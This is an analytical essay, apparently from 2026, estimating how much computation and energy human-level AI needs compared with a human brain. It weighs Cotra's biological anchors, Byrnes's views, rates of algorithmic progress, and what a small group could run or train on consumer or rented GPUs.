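But a short genome can give the brain a good start. One rule about which types of cell should connect can set up millions of synapses. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, so genes can build at least some skills into a brain without much learning. Genes can't specify a large body of detailed knowledge, or skills such as reading that are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for.

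The genome may also hold a very good learning algorithm, which could have been hard to find even though the genome is small. A password made of 100 random bits fits in 13 bytes, but guessing it would take about 6 × 10^29 attempts on average. Evolution does better than random guessing because it keeps partial improvements and builds on them, but we still can't infer the length of its search from the size of the genome.

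Whether to count that search depends on the comparison. An upbringing is the right comparison for a single training run, because nobody has to repeat evolution to raise another child, just as xAI didn't have to reinvent neural networks to train Grok 4. The closest equivalent to evolution is the research that comes before the run. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run made up less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models they never released.

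If Grok 4 had a similar share, its development took at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is tiny compared with any estimate for evolution, so including the search on both sides makes AI appear to need far less computation than people. The comparison is unfair to evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence and whose computation mostly went into small animals finding food. It also favors AI, because models learn from text that people wrote, and the computation behind that text isn't counted. Children also learn from the results of earlier human thought, through teachers and books.

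### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, used these possibilities to forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. She used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and called each estimate an anchor. The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's 2022 summary. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

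| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 200,000 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 20 billion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 200 trillion |

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a model takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. Epoch AI's summary gives a first figure of about 10^27 FLOP, already 1,000 times the plain 10^24. Cotra thought even that was far too low and raised it to 10^28, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She also argued that the lower figure would have made transformative AI quite likely with about as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's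 program for the video game StarCraft, and nobody had built such a system.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. Her total of 10^41 FLOP works out at about 5,000 FLOP/s for each animal over some 600 million years. Copying evolution could take even more, because the computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment. But a sensible engineer would not copy it that literally, and could leave out most of the simple animals, such as worms.

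The other anchors lie in between. The neural network anchors start with a model that does as much computing per second of experience as the brain, then use results from machine learning to estimate how much data it needs. That estimate depends on the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon ranges from a second to about 30 years. The genome anchor gives the model only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Training then has to find a good design from occasional signs of success, as evolution did, but it searches much more efficiently. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because existing models look nothing like a genome.

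10^24 and 10^41 differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so we can hardly determine from biology alone how much compute training requires. The lower figure might be enough for someone who already knew the brain's learning algorithm and could run it efficiently on chips. Someone who had to find an equally good one might need any amount between the two figures, or less than 10^24 if better algorithms exist.

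### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra combined the anchors with trends in prices, spending and algorithms and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to the essay *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imaginary conversations with people who made such forecasts, starting with Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed depends on the method, and that nobody knows what method will work. He thinks brains and machines use computation, like energy, too differently for such comparisons to help. He also expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

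*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which looks back from 2026, finds that Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Progress came mostly from larger training runs and steady improvements in efficiency, as Cotra expected, and the sudden change of method that Yudkowsky had in mind had not come. But he was right that her dates were too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. She had assumed a gain of about 30% a year, largely from one study of image classifiers, while the actual rate for leading models was closer to 200%, or a tripling every year. With bigger budgets and cheaper chips included, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

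Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so they go out of date as methods improve. If the threefold annual gain has continued, one FLOP in 2026 does as much as about 730 did in 2020. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020, which is already above her lifetime anchor but less than a thousandth of her lowest neural network anchor.

Yudkowsky's objection most weakens forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The argument from a person's upbringing only has to establish that some procedure can produce general intelligence with a certain amount of computation. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, including its learning, then running at that rate for a billion seconds is enough to educate one mind. This holds even if the first human-level AI is very different from the brain. The argument doesn't show when anyone will find such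 a procedure, and it doesn't account for where the brain's starting design comes from.

### Copying and Altman's remark

Sam Altman has said that training a human takes a lot of energy too, as Afifi-Sabet reported in July 2026. This is a weak defence of AI's energy use if we compare one person with one model. Feeding someone for 25 years takes 22 MWh, and training Grok 4 took 14,000 times as much. Including the energy used by evolution on the human side would reverse the comparison, but that energy has already been used, whether or not a developer trains another model.

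Copying makes the remark much more convincing. After training a model, a developer can run as many identical copies as it has chips for, while every new doctor or programmer has to learn the job from the beginning. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, which would take a little over an hour to download on a fast home internet connection of a gigabit per second. A group that can get hold of a trained model therefore doesn't have to pay for the training.

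Training Grok 4 took as much energy as feeding 14,000 people through their upbringing. If 14,000 copies each did one person's work, the training energy per copy would therefore equal the energy for feeding one person for that time. With a million copies, each one's share would be 0.31 MWh, a seventieth of the 22 MWh for a person. Genewein and colleagues expect the number of possible copies to keep growing. They calculate that if the trends of the past decade lasted another ten years, ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive, could run for every one that can run today.

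However, a person may use an education for 40 years, while developers replace their best models at least once a year. With 40 training runs the size of Grok 4's, each of the million copies would account for about 12 MWh of training energy, more than half of what it takes to raise a person. AI would also save little of the energy used to raise people, because parents don't raise children to supply the economy with workers.

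Copies of a model are also less adaptable than the people they might replace. A person can use something new within seconds of hearing it, and the brain then consolidates it during sleep, with the whole body using about 0.8 kilowatt-hours over eight hours. A language model can use new information while it is in the prompt, but lasting changes usually require more training. Olin-Ammentorp knows of no method that updates a large model as selectively and efficiently as a brain updates itself. A million copies in a million workplaces would start with the same knowledge and mistakes, and each would need its own notes or further training to learn how its workplace does things.

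## Dividing the gap between hardware and learning algorithm

Training one of the largest AI models takes about 50,000 times as much energy as a person's brain uses in its first 32 years. Chips may use more energy per operation than the brain does, and training may take more operations than a brain needs to learn. A small group can't redesign its chips, but it might find a training method that takes fewer operations, so the energy it could save depends on how much of the gap comes from the extra operations.

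### The two factors

The energy a computation uses is its number of operations divided by the operations per joule. Comparing a training run with a brain's lifetime therefore gives

training energy ÷ lifetime energy = (training FLOP ÷ lifetime compute) × (brain's FLOP per joule ÷ chips' FLOP per joule)

The ratio of FLOP is the algorithm's share of the gap, and the ratio of FLOP per joule is the hardware's share. "Algorithm" is a loose label, because the number of FLOP also depends on the training data and on how much the developer wants the model to know.

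A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, uses 10^15 joules on hardware that achieves 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in a billion seconds, so the total gap is a factor of 50,000. The table divides this gap between hardware and learning algorithm for different estimates of the brain's FLOP/s.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Algorithm's share | Brain's FLOP per joule | Hardware's share | Total gap |
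|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 | 5 × 10^11 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^12 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 | 5 × 10^13 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 | 5 × 10^15 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The total is the same in every row because the brain's FLOP/s cancels out. If better neuroscience shows that the brain performs ten times as many operations as estimated, then it also performs ten times as many per joule, so a factor of ten moves from the algorithm's share of the gap to the hardware's.

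Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics follows from this. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes estimates, an algorithm as good as the brain's could cut the energy for training by a factor of 5,000. Someone who thinks the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s would attribute a factor of 100 million to hardware and 1/2,000 to the algorithm. AI would then already learn with far fewer operations than a brain does.

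Better chips would narrow the total gap, but only by reducing the hardware's share of it. At 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which a Rubin data centre could achieve with 8-bit arithmetic, the same run would use about 9,000 times as much energy as the brain.

### What the algorithm's share includes

A training run produces something different from an upbringing, since a frontier model learns far more facts than anyone could in 32 years. If its knowledge were worth the educations of 100 specialists, the middle estimate of the algorithm's share would fall from 500 to 5 per education. Developers also train on extra text to make models cheaper to run.

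For abilities that people have and models lack, the share could be much larger than 500, or impossible to calculate. Byrnes gives an example in the comments under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on why AI needs so much data. He says no general-purpose learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The essay's writer gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could manage it with about two years of varied driving experience.

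Some of the extra computation may go into learning what people already know when they start a task. The essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple platform game, so that players could no longer recognise them. People took over 20 minutes to finish, compared with under two minutes for the original. Removing most of these visual cues hardly affected a learning program on a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on them. The experiment shows how much prior knowledge helps, but not how much of it people inherit and how much they learn in childhood.

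Developers may be able to supply some of this structure with little training. In another study the essay describes, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns, each with a rule the model had to infer, before training it on any text. The model then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained from scratch, and did better than one first trained on ten times as much web text. This gain is useful but far smaller than a factor of 500.

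### Algorithms that suit one kind of hardware

A better algorithm would close the algorithm's share of the gap only if chips ran it as efficiently as they run current methods. The brain's algorithm may need sparse firing and memory located where the computing happens, and GPUs handle both badly.

Suppose someone discovers the brain's algorithm and it takes 10^14 useful operations per second. A lifetime of learning would take 10^23 FLOP. At 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, that is 56 MWh, or 5,000 times less than the run in the table. But copying the cortex's sparse wiring onto a GPU might take 1,000 dense operations for each useful one, according to the reply to Byrnes, apparently by Cannell. The total would then be 10^26 FLOP and 56,000 MWh, only five times less than the run in the table.

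One could assign the wasted operations to either the hardware's or the algorithm's share of the gap without changing the total energy used. Counting them all as FLOP makes the algorithm look as if it needs more computation, while counting only the useful operations makes the chip look inefficient.

The brain's way of adjusting its synapses may also be a poor fit for chips. Current models learn by backpropagation, which relies on a backward pass through the network. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* explains that neurons almost certainly don't do this, because it needs closely coordinated signals across many layers. Researchers have invented learning rules that could work in a brain, but many have to run the network several times before each update or keep extra networks alongside it. None has yet matched backpropagation for training large models on GPUs.

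Chip makers also adapt their hardware to the algorithms people use. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes notes that since 2019 GPUs have probably become better suited to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A very different algorithm would start without that advantage. Byrnes still expects programmers to avoid much of the waste by rewriting the brain's algorithm to suit chips, but they would first have to understand the algorithm.

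### A missing core of intelligence

Byrnes thinks AI needs so much computation because language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human cortex has. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, that together run a roughly uniform learning algorithm. The design fits in a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

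He believes that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, and that developers make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. One of his tests for real general intelligence is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks language models will never do this, but that an AI with the core could, after training with less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022.

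For that forecast to come true, an AI would have to learn with less compute than the brain uses. Training PaLM in 2022 took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is a fortieth of what a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s would use in 32 years, or a quarter if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s. The AI would have to use fewer operations per second of experience than the brain does, or need much less than 32 years of experience.

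The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm than today's exists, at least for learning from little data. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple, since even a small genome can encode a complicated design. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the brain learns so well because of its reward functions, the built-in signals that make some experiences worth seeking, rather than its architecture. If he is right, copying the cortex alone might not reproduce the brain's ability to learn.

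### Steady gains with current methods

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that much of the brain's apparent advantage comes from its prior knowledge, its size and its ability to learn from imagined experience. AI can already do some of this. EfficientZero V2, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment, beat the human average on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It needed less real experience because it did more computation for each moment of play. According to the essay, most ways of matching human data efficiency will probably work like this, and so will need more computation than today's largest models.

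Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. A person replaying a game in their head isn't focusing on anything else, so imagination takes some of the same limited time as real experience.

The essay also suggests that the brain learns from less data because it has more synapses than models have parameters. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, considers this explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) and finds it insufficient. He uses a formula that researchers fitted to language models:

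loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. With unlimited parameters the A term disappears, so the B term can grow by the same amount without raising the loss. In a model that makes the best use of its training compute, the two terms are roughly equal, so the B term can double. With β at about 0.3, D can then fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. People learn from thousands to millions of times less text than models do, so Patel concludes that human learning follows a different scaling curve.

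This supports Byrnes's view that the brain learns differently. But the formula describes one family of models predicting text, and no one has tested it with anything close to unlimited parameters. The formula also doesn't show that the brain's way of learning takes less computation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

People often object to Byrnes that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. In 2025 he answered by comparing the search for one to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A proof would earn $1 million and lasting fame, but nobody had found one. He added that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

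AI helped to prove it in November 2026, after two earlier results that year. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's language model Claude to disprove another well-known conjecture. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of the relevant numbers known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

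Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude, on 20 November, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November, Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

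Byrnes's answer to the objection is convincing. A problem can go unsolved for more than 160 years and still have a solution, so the failure to find a better learning algorithm doesn't show that none exists. Even the 76,000-line version of the proof is hardly simple, though a formal proof spells out far more than a mathematician would write.

Byrnes was less accurate about language models. He thought that they were limited by existing human knowledge and would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and programming tools. A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis has gone beyond both limits. Developers have moved past training models only to imitate people, at least in mathematics, by rewarding them for answers that a computer can check. Byrnes had expected this kind of training not to be enough for superintelligence, and the proof doesn't settle that question, because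 tasks such as running a company for years offer few such checks.

The proof also doesn't show that current methods are efficient, only what they can achieve with a great deal of computing. The algorithm's share of the gap could still be 500 or 50,000. The proof does make it more likely that a language model will help find a better learning algorithm. Byrnes doubted that one would, but said it would matter little to his argument, which is mainly about what happens after a better algorithm is found. One difficulty is that researchers have to train a model to find out whether a learning algorithm works, whereas a computer can check a proof line by line.

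### How quickly training becomes more efficient

The algorithm's share can also shrink through many smaller improvements. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

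Later estimates of algorithmic progress are often higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Soares leads, studied models from 2023 to 2025. It measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. For each level, the analysis fitted a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

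Inefficient early models such as Grok 3 could exaggerate these rates, since almost any later model would look like a big improvement. The estimate's defender replied on LessWrong that gains were still 16- to 26-fold a year at three levels of ability without such models. Critics also pointed out that newer models may be better trained for the particular tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

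Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It also explains why a latecomer can save so much compute. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. A group can save compute this way only if someone else has already trained the larger model.

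### Better data and larger scale

Much of this progress came from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly available training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, they found that newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the two raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is less than the product of the separate gains. Better data reduces the algorithm's share in the identity, but it doesn't bring the learning method closer to the brain's.

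Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training a language model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later. He roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 5 from better learning algorithms. He guesses that learning algorithms have improved by less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself. He sees this as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best that one approach allows, and then need a new approach to go much further.

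Other gains appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, with different amounts of compute. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the large runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the researchers could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested.

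This also makes the annual rate of progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a developer trains the same Transformer algorithm with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but there is no algorithmic progress relative to an earlier Transformer of the same kind.

Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for large runs extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. This makes the precise total doubtful, though the advantage clearly grew within the experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from an earlier version of the study, estimates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 for developers whose runs kept growing, but only 155-fold for someone limited to 10^18 FLOP. Forethought infers that a legal limit on the size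 of training runs would slow progress more than the usual estimates suggest.

At the middle estimate, the algorithm's share of the gap is a factor of 500. The table shows how long it would take to gain that factor if each rate continued.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to gain a factor of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, forecast for catch-up progress | 20-fold | 2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3 |
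| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing compute | 2.1-fold | 8 |
| Forethought, at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 10 |
| Patel and Han, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 14 |

These times cover only reducing the compute needed to train a model with the abilities of a 2025 model, not adding the human abilities it lacks. The fastest rates describe developers who can learn from stronger models, so the rates for small runs are a better guide for a group working alone. Even the 1.9-fold rate includes the one-time switch to Transformers, so a group that already uses them should expect a lower rate.

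A sudden discovery of the kind Byrnes expects could make all these rates irrelevant. But developers with the most compute gained the most from the Transformer, the biggest change in the period, and the same might be true of a brain-like algorithm. The brain's lifetime compute is at least 10^22 FLOP, 100,000 times as much as the largest LSTM experiments, so a small group could test the right idea on a few chips and see only a modest improvement. Byrnes instead expects the new algorithm to need so little compute that researchers can test and improve it quickly.

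## Working out what a small group could run or train

A small group with a learning algorithm as good as the brain's would still need a computer that can do the operations fast enough, store what the system has learned, and move that information to the processor in time. The table gives peak figures for three budgets: one NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming GPU, 16 of NVIDIA's H100 data centre GPUs, and $3 million of rented time. At $2.74 an hour, a typical price in October 2026, $3 million rents about 500 H100s for three months.

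| Budget | FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 24 GB | 1 TB/s |
| 16 H100s | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.3 TB | 54 TB/s |
| 500 H100s for three months | 4.9 × 10^17 | 40 TB | 1,700 TB/s |

Going by computing rate alone, the gaming GPU could run a mind that needs 10^13 FLOP/s and is almost fast enough for one that needs 10^14. Sixteen H100s could run one that needs 10^16, and the rented cluster could run one that needs 10^17, the top of the usual range for the brain. Memory is harder to judge because estimates of how much a mind needs differ far more than estimates of its FLOP/s.

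### Byrnes's gaming PC

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he also gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. People had reportedly bought 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, mostly for gaming at home. Byrnes argued that if one card is enough, only totalitarian surveillance could control who runs such an AI.

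The card nearly reaches his 10^14 FLOP/s. To estimate the memory, he started from GPT-3, whose parameters take up 700 GB as 32-bit numbers, and guessed that compression could reduce this to 100 GB with a minor loss of performance. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much knowledge of vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on as any person does. A person's share would then be about 1 GB. At least a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so for the whole cortex he got

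100 GB ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 GB

Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years also comes to about 10 GB, and even this rate seemed a bit high to Byrnes. An RTX 4090 can hold 10 GB in its memory and could read all of it 100 times a second.

Yudkowsky went much further, saying it might take people a hundred or a thousand years to get fairly close to running a human-level mind on a home computer from 1995. Such a machine had perhaps 16 megabytes of memory and did around 10^8 operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest usual estimate for the brain. Byrnes doubted that 16 megabytes could hold enough knowledge of the world. He also thought the question made no practical difference, because if an RTX 4090 is enough, human-level AI can already run on hardware that ordinary people own.

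### How much memory a mind needs

Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, although measurements suggest that a synapse's strength can carry 4.7 bits. Byrnes explains the gap by arguing that synapses calculate as well as store information. If the brain uses one fact in 1,000 calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to represent that fact. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably learn to detect edges separately, while a program could store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes had no equally good explanation for the rest.

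In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text might compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also knew phone books, which compress less well. Byrnes kept his 75% figure because he thought his other estimates left enough margin.

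The correction matters because 100 GB doesn't fit in the card's 24 GB of memory. Even if it did, the card would take a tenth of a second to read it all. Byrnes's best defence is that a mind doesn't consult everything it knows for every thought. People often need a hint before they remember something, so most of what they know must be inactive most of the time. A PC could keep the inactive part in its ordinary memory and load pieces onto the card as needed, but whether this would be fast enough depends on an algorithm that nobody has.

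Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the information a mind stores with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. So 100 GB may be enough to run a mind that has already been trained, but too little to train it. If, as Byrnes believes, a real AGI has to keep learning while it works, running it is hard to separate from training it. He guesses that updating the unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the brain's synaptic operations.

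Counting synapses gives a far larger figure. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 59 to 590 terabytes would fill the memory of 2,500 to 25,000 RTX 4090s, or 740 to 7,400 H100s. Cannell's figure of about 1,000 GPUs comes from the same kind of count. He writes in *Brain Efficiency* that a single GPU of 2021 could do the calculations for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. On figures from the computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post, 17 H100s running at their advertised speed could do the brain's operations, but storing its 68 terabytes of weights would take 850.

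According to the reply to Byrnes that appears to be by Cannell, the brain's 10^14 synaptic operations a second would need 10^14 bytes a second of memory bandwidth if each operation fetches about a byte. A hundred RTX 4090s would provide that bandwidth but hold only 2.4 terabytes between them, so on this view memory capacity would still be the tighter limit.

By Cannell's figure, running the mind would take more than a home computer, but a small company could afford it. With $3 million, it could rent 1,000 H100s for 46 days at $2.74 an hour each. In that time they would run 1,000 copies of the mind, which would do about 125 years of thinking in total.

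Existing models support Byrnes on factual knowledge, since a file of under 100 GB can hold more facts than any person knows. He adds that models for recognising speech, analysing images and controlling robots probably compress to less than a gigabyte each, and asks what the other hundreds of gigabytes in a brain could contain. One commenter objected that this assumes its conclusion, because nobody knows whether the models of 2022 had enough capacity for human-level ability. Tens or hundreds of gigabytes seem more plausible to me than tens of terabytes for running a trained human-level system, but this is a judgement, since nobody has written that software yet.

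### What personal computers can run now

Personal computers already run capable models. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each token on about a million standalone questions. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. A model succeeded on a chat prompt if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. On the other questions, it had to get the right answer.

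The best such model from 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of the questions, the best from 2024 on 48.7%, and the best from 2025 on 71.3%. The 2025 model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which fits in the 128 GB of memory on an Apple Mac Studio. The study's figures imply that the Mac's GPU drew about 170 watts while running it, eight to nine times as much as a brain. Success per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years, and better models contributed more than better chips.

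Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report a success rate of 88.7%, but this counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right. Nobody can pick the right model for every question in advance, and with that many attempts at multiple-choice questions, some answers will be right by luck. The 71.3% figure is a better guide to what one person with one computer can expect.

Later tests in the same study used newer models as agents. On 80 command-line tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on the Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s. On 165 research-assistant tasks, it succeeded 14.2% of the time on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. The Mac, which ran a compressed version of the model, took about 11 times as long and used two to three times as much energy. An iPhone 16 Pro running a small model drew 9.5 watts, less than half of what a brain uses, and answered 38% of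 a sample of questions correctly, taking 37 seconds for each.

None of these machines could have trained the models they ran. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training GPT-OSS-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. One gaming GPU running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need almost 1,600 years to do that much computation.

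### The price of a lifetime of learning

An H100 that reaches about 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers does 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At $2 an hour, the middle estimate of the brain's lifetime compute would cost

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3,600 s per hour) × $2 per hour ≈ $1.4 million

Two dollars an hour is now too low an estimate for renting an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40%. It attributed the rise to soaring demand for Claude and for open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised money on chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These prices raise the cost of 10^24 FLOP to $1.9 million and $2.5 million, respectively.

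Newer chips don't lower the cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that a B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. At 40% of its peak speed, a B200 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10^24 FLOP would cost $2.6 million. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve all these prices, and a group that reached only 20% of peak speed would pay twice as much.

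| Brain's FLOP/s | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Time on one GPU at 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | $14,000 | $19,000 | 3 years |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | $140,000 | $190,000 | 32 years |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | $1.4 million | $1.9 million | 320 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | $140 million | $190 million | 32,000 years |

A small company could pay for any of these except the last. Cannell's memory requirement wouldn't add much to the rent, because 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days for the same $1.9 million.

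If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, a gaming GPU runs at about the same speed, so training a system on one with a human lifetime's worth of computation would take about 30 years. Byrnes pointed out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes concluded that if the ratio for AGI is closer to 20, and one gaming PC can run it, people could also train it on hardware that nobody can trace. That follows, but training it on one PC would take 20 years.

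Byrnes went further in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he guessed that one consumer GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. This is practical only if the algorithm needs much less compute than the brain's, which Byrnes expects. He forecast that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute used in 2022. If we take Google's PaLM as the standard, that is at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which one GPU could do in under ten months. He didn't defend the forecast there, and it rests largely on his own views about what the brain computes.

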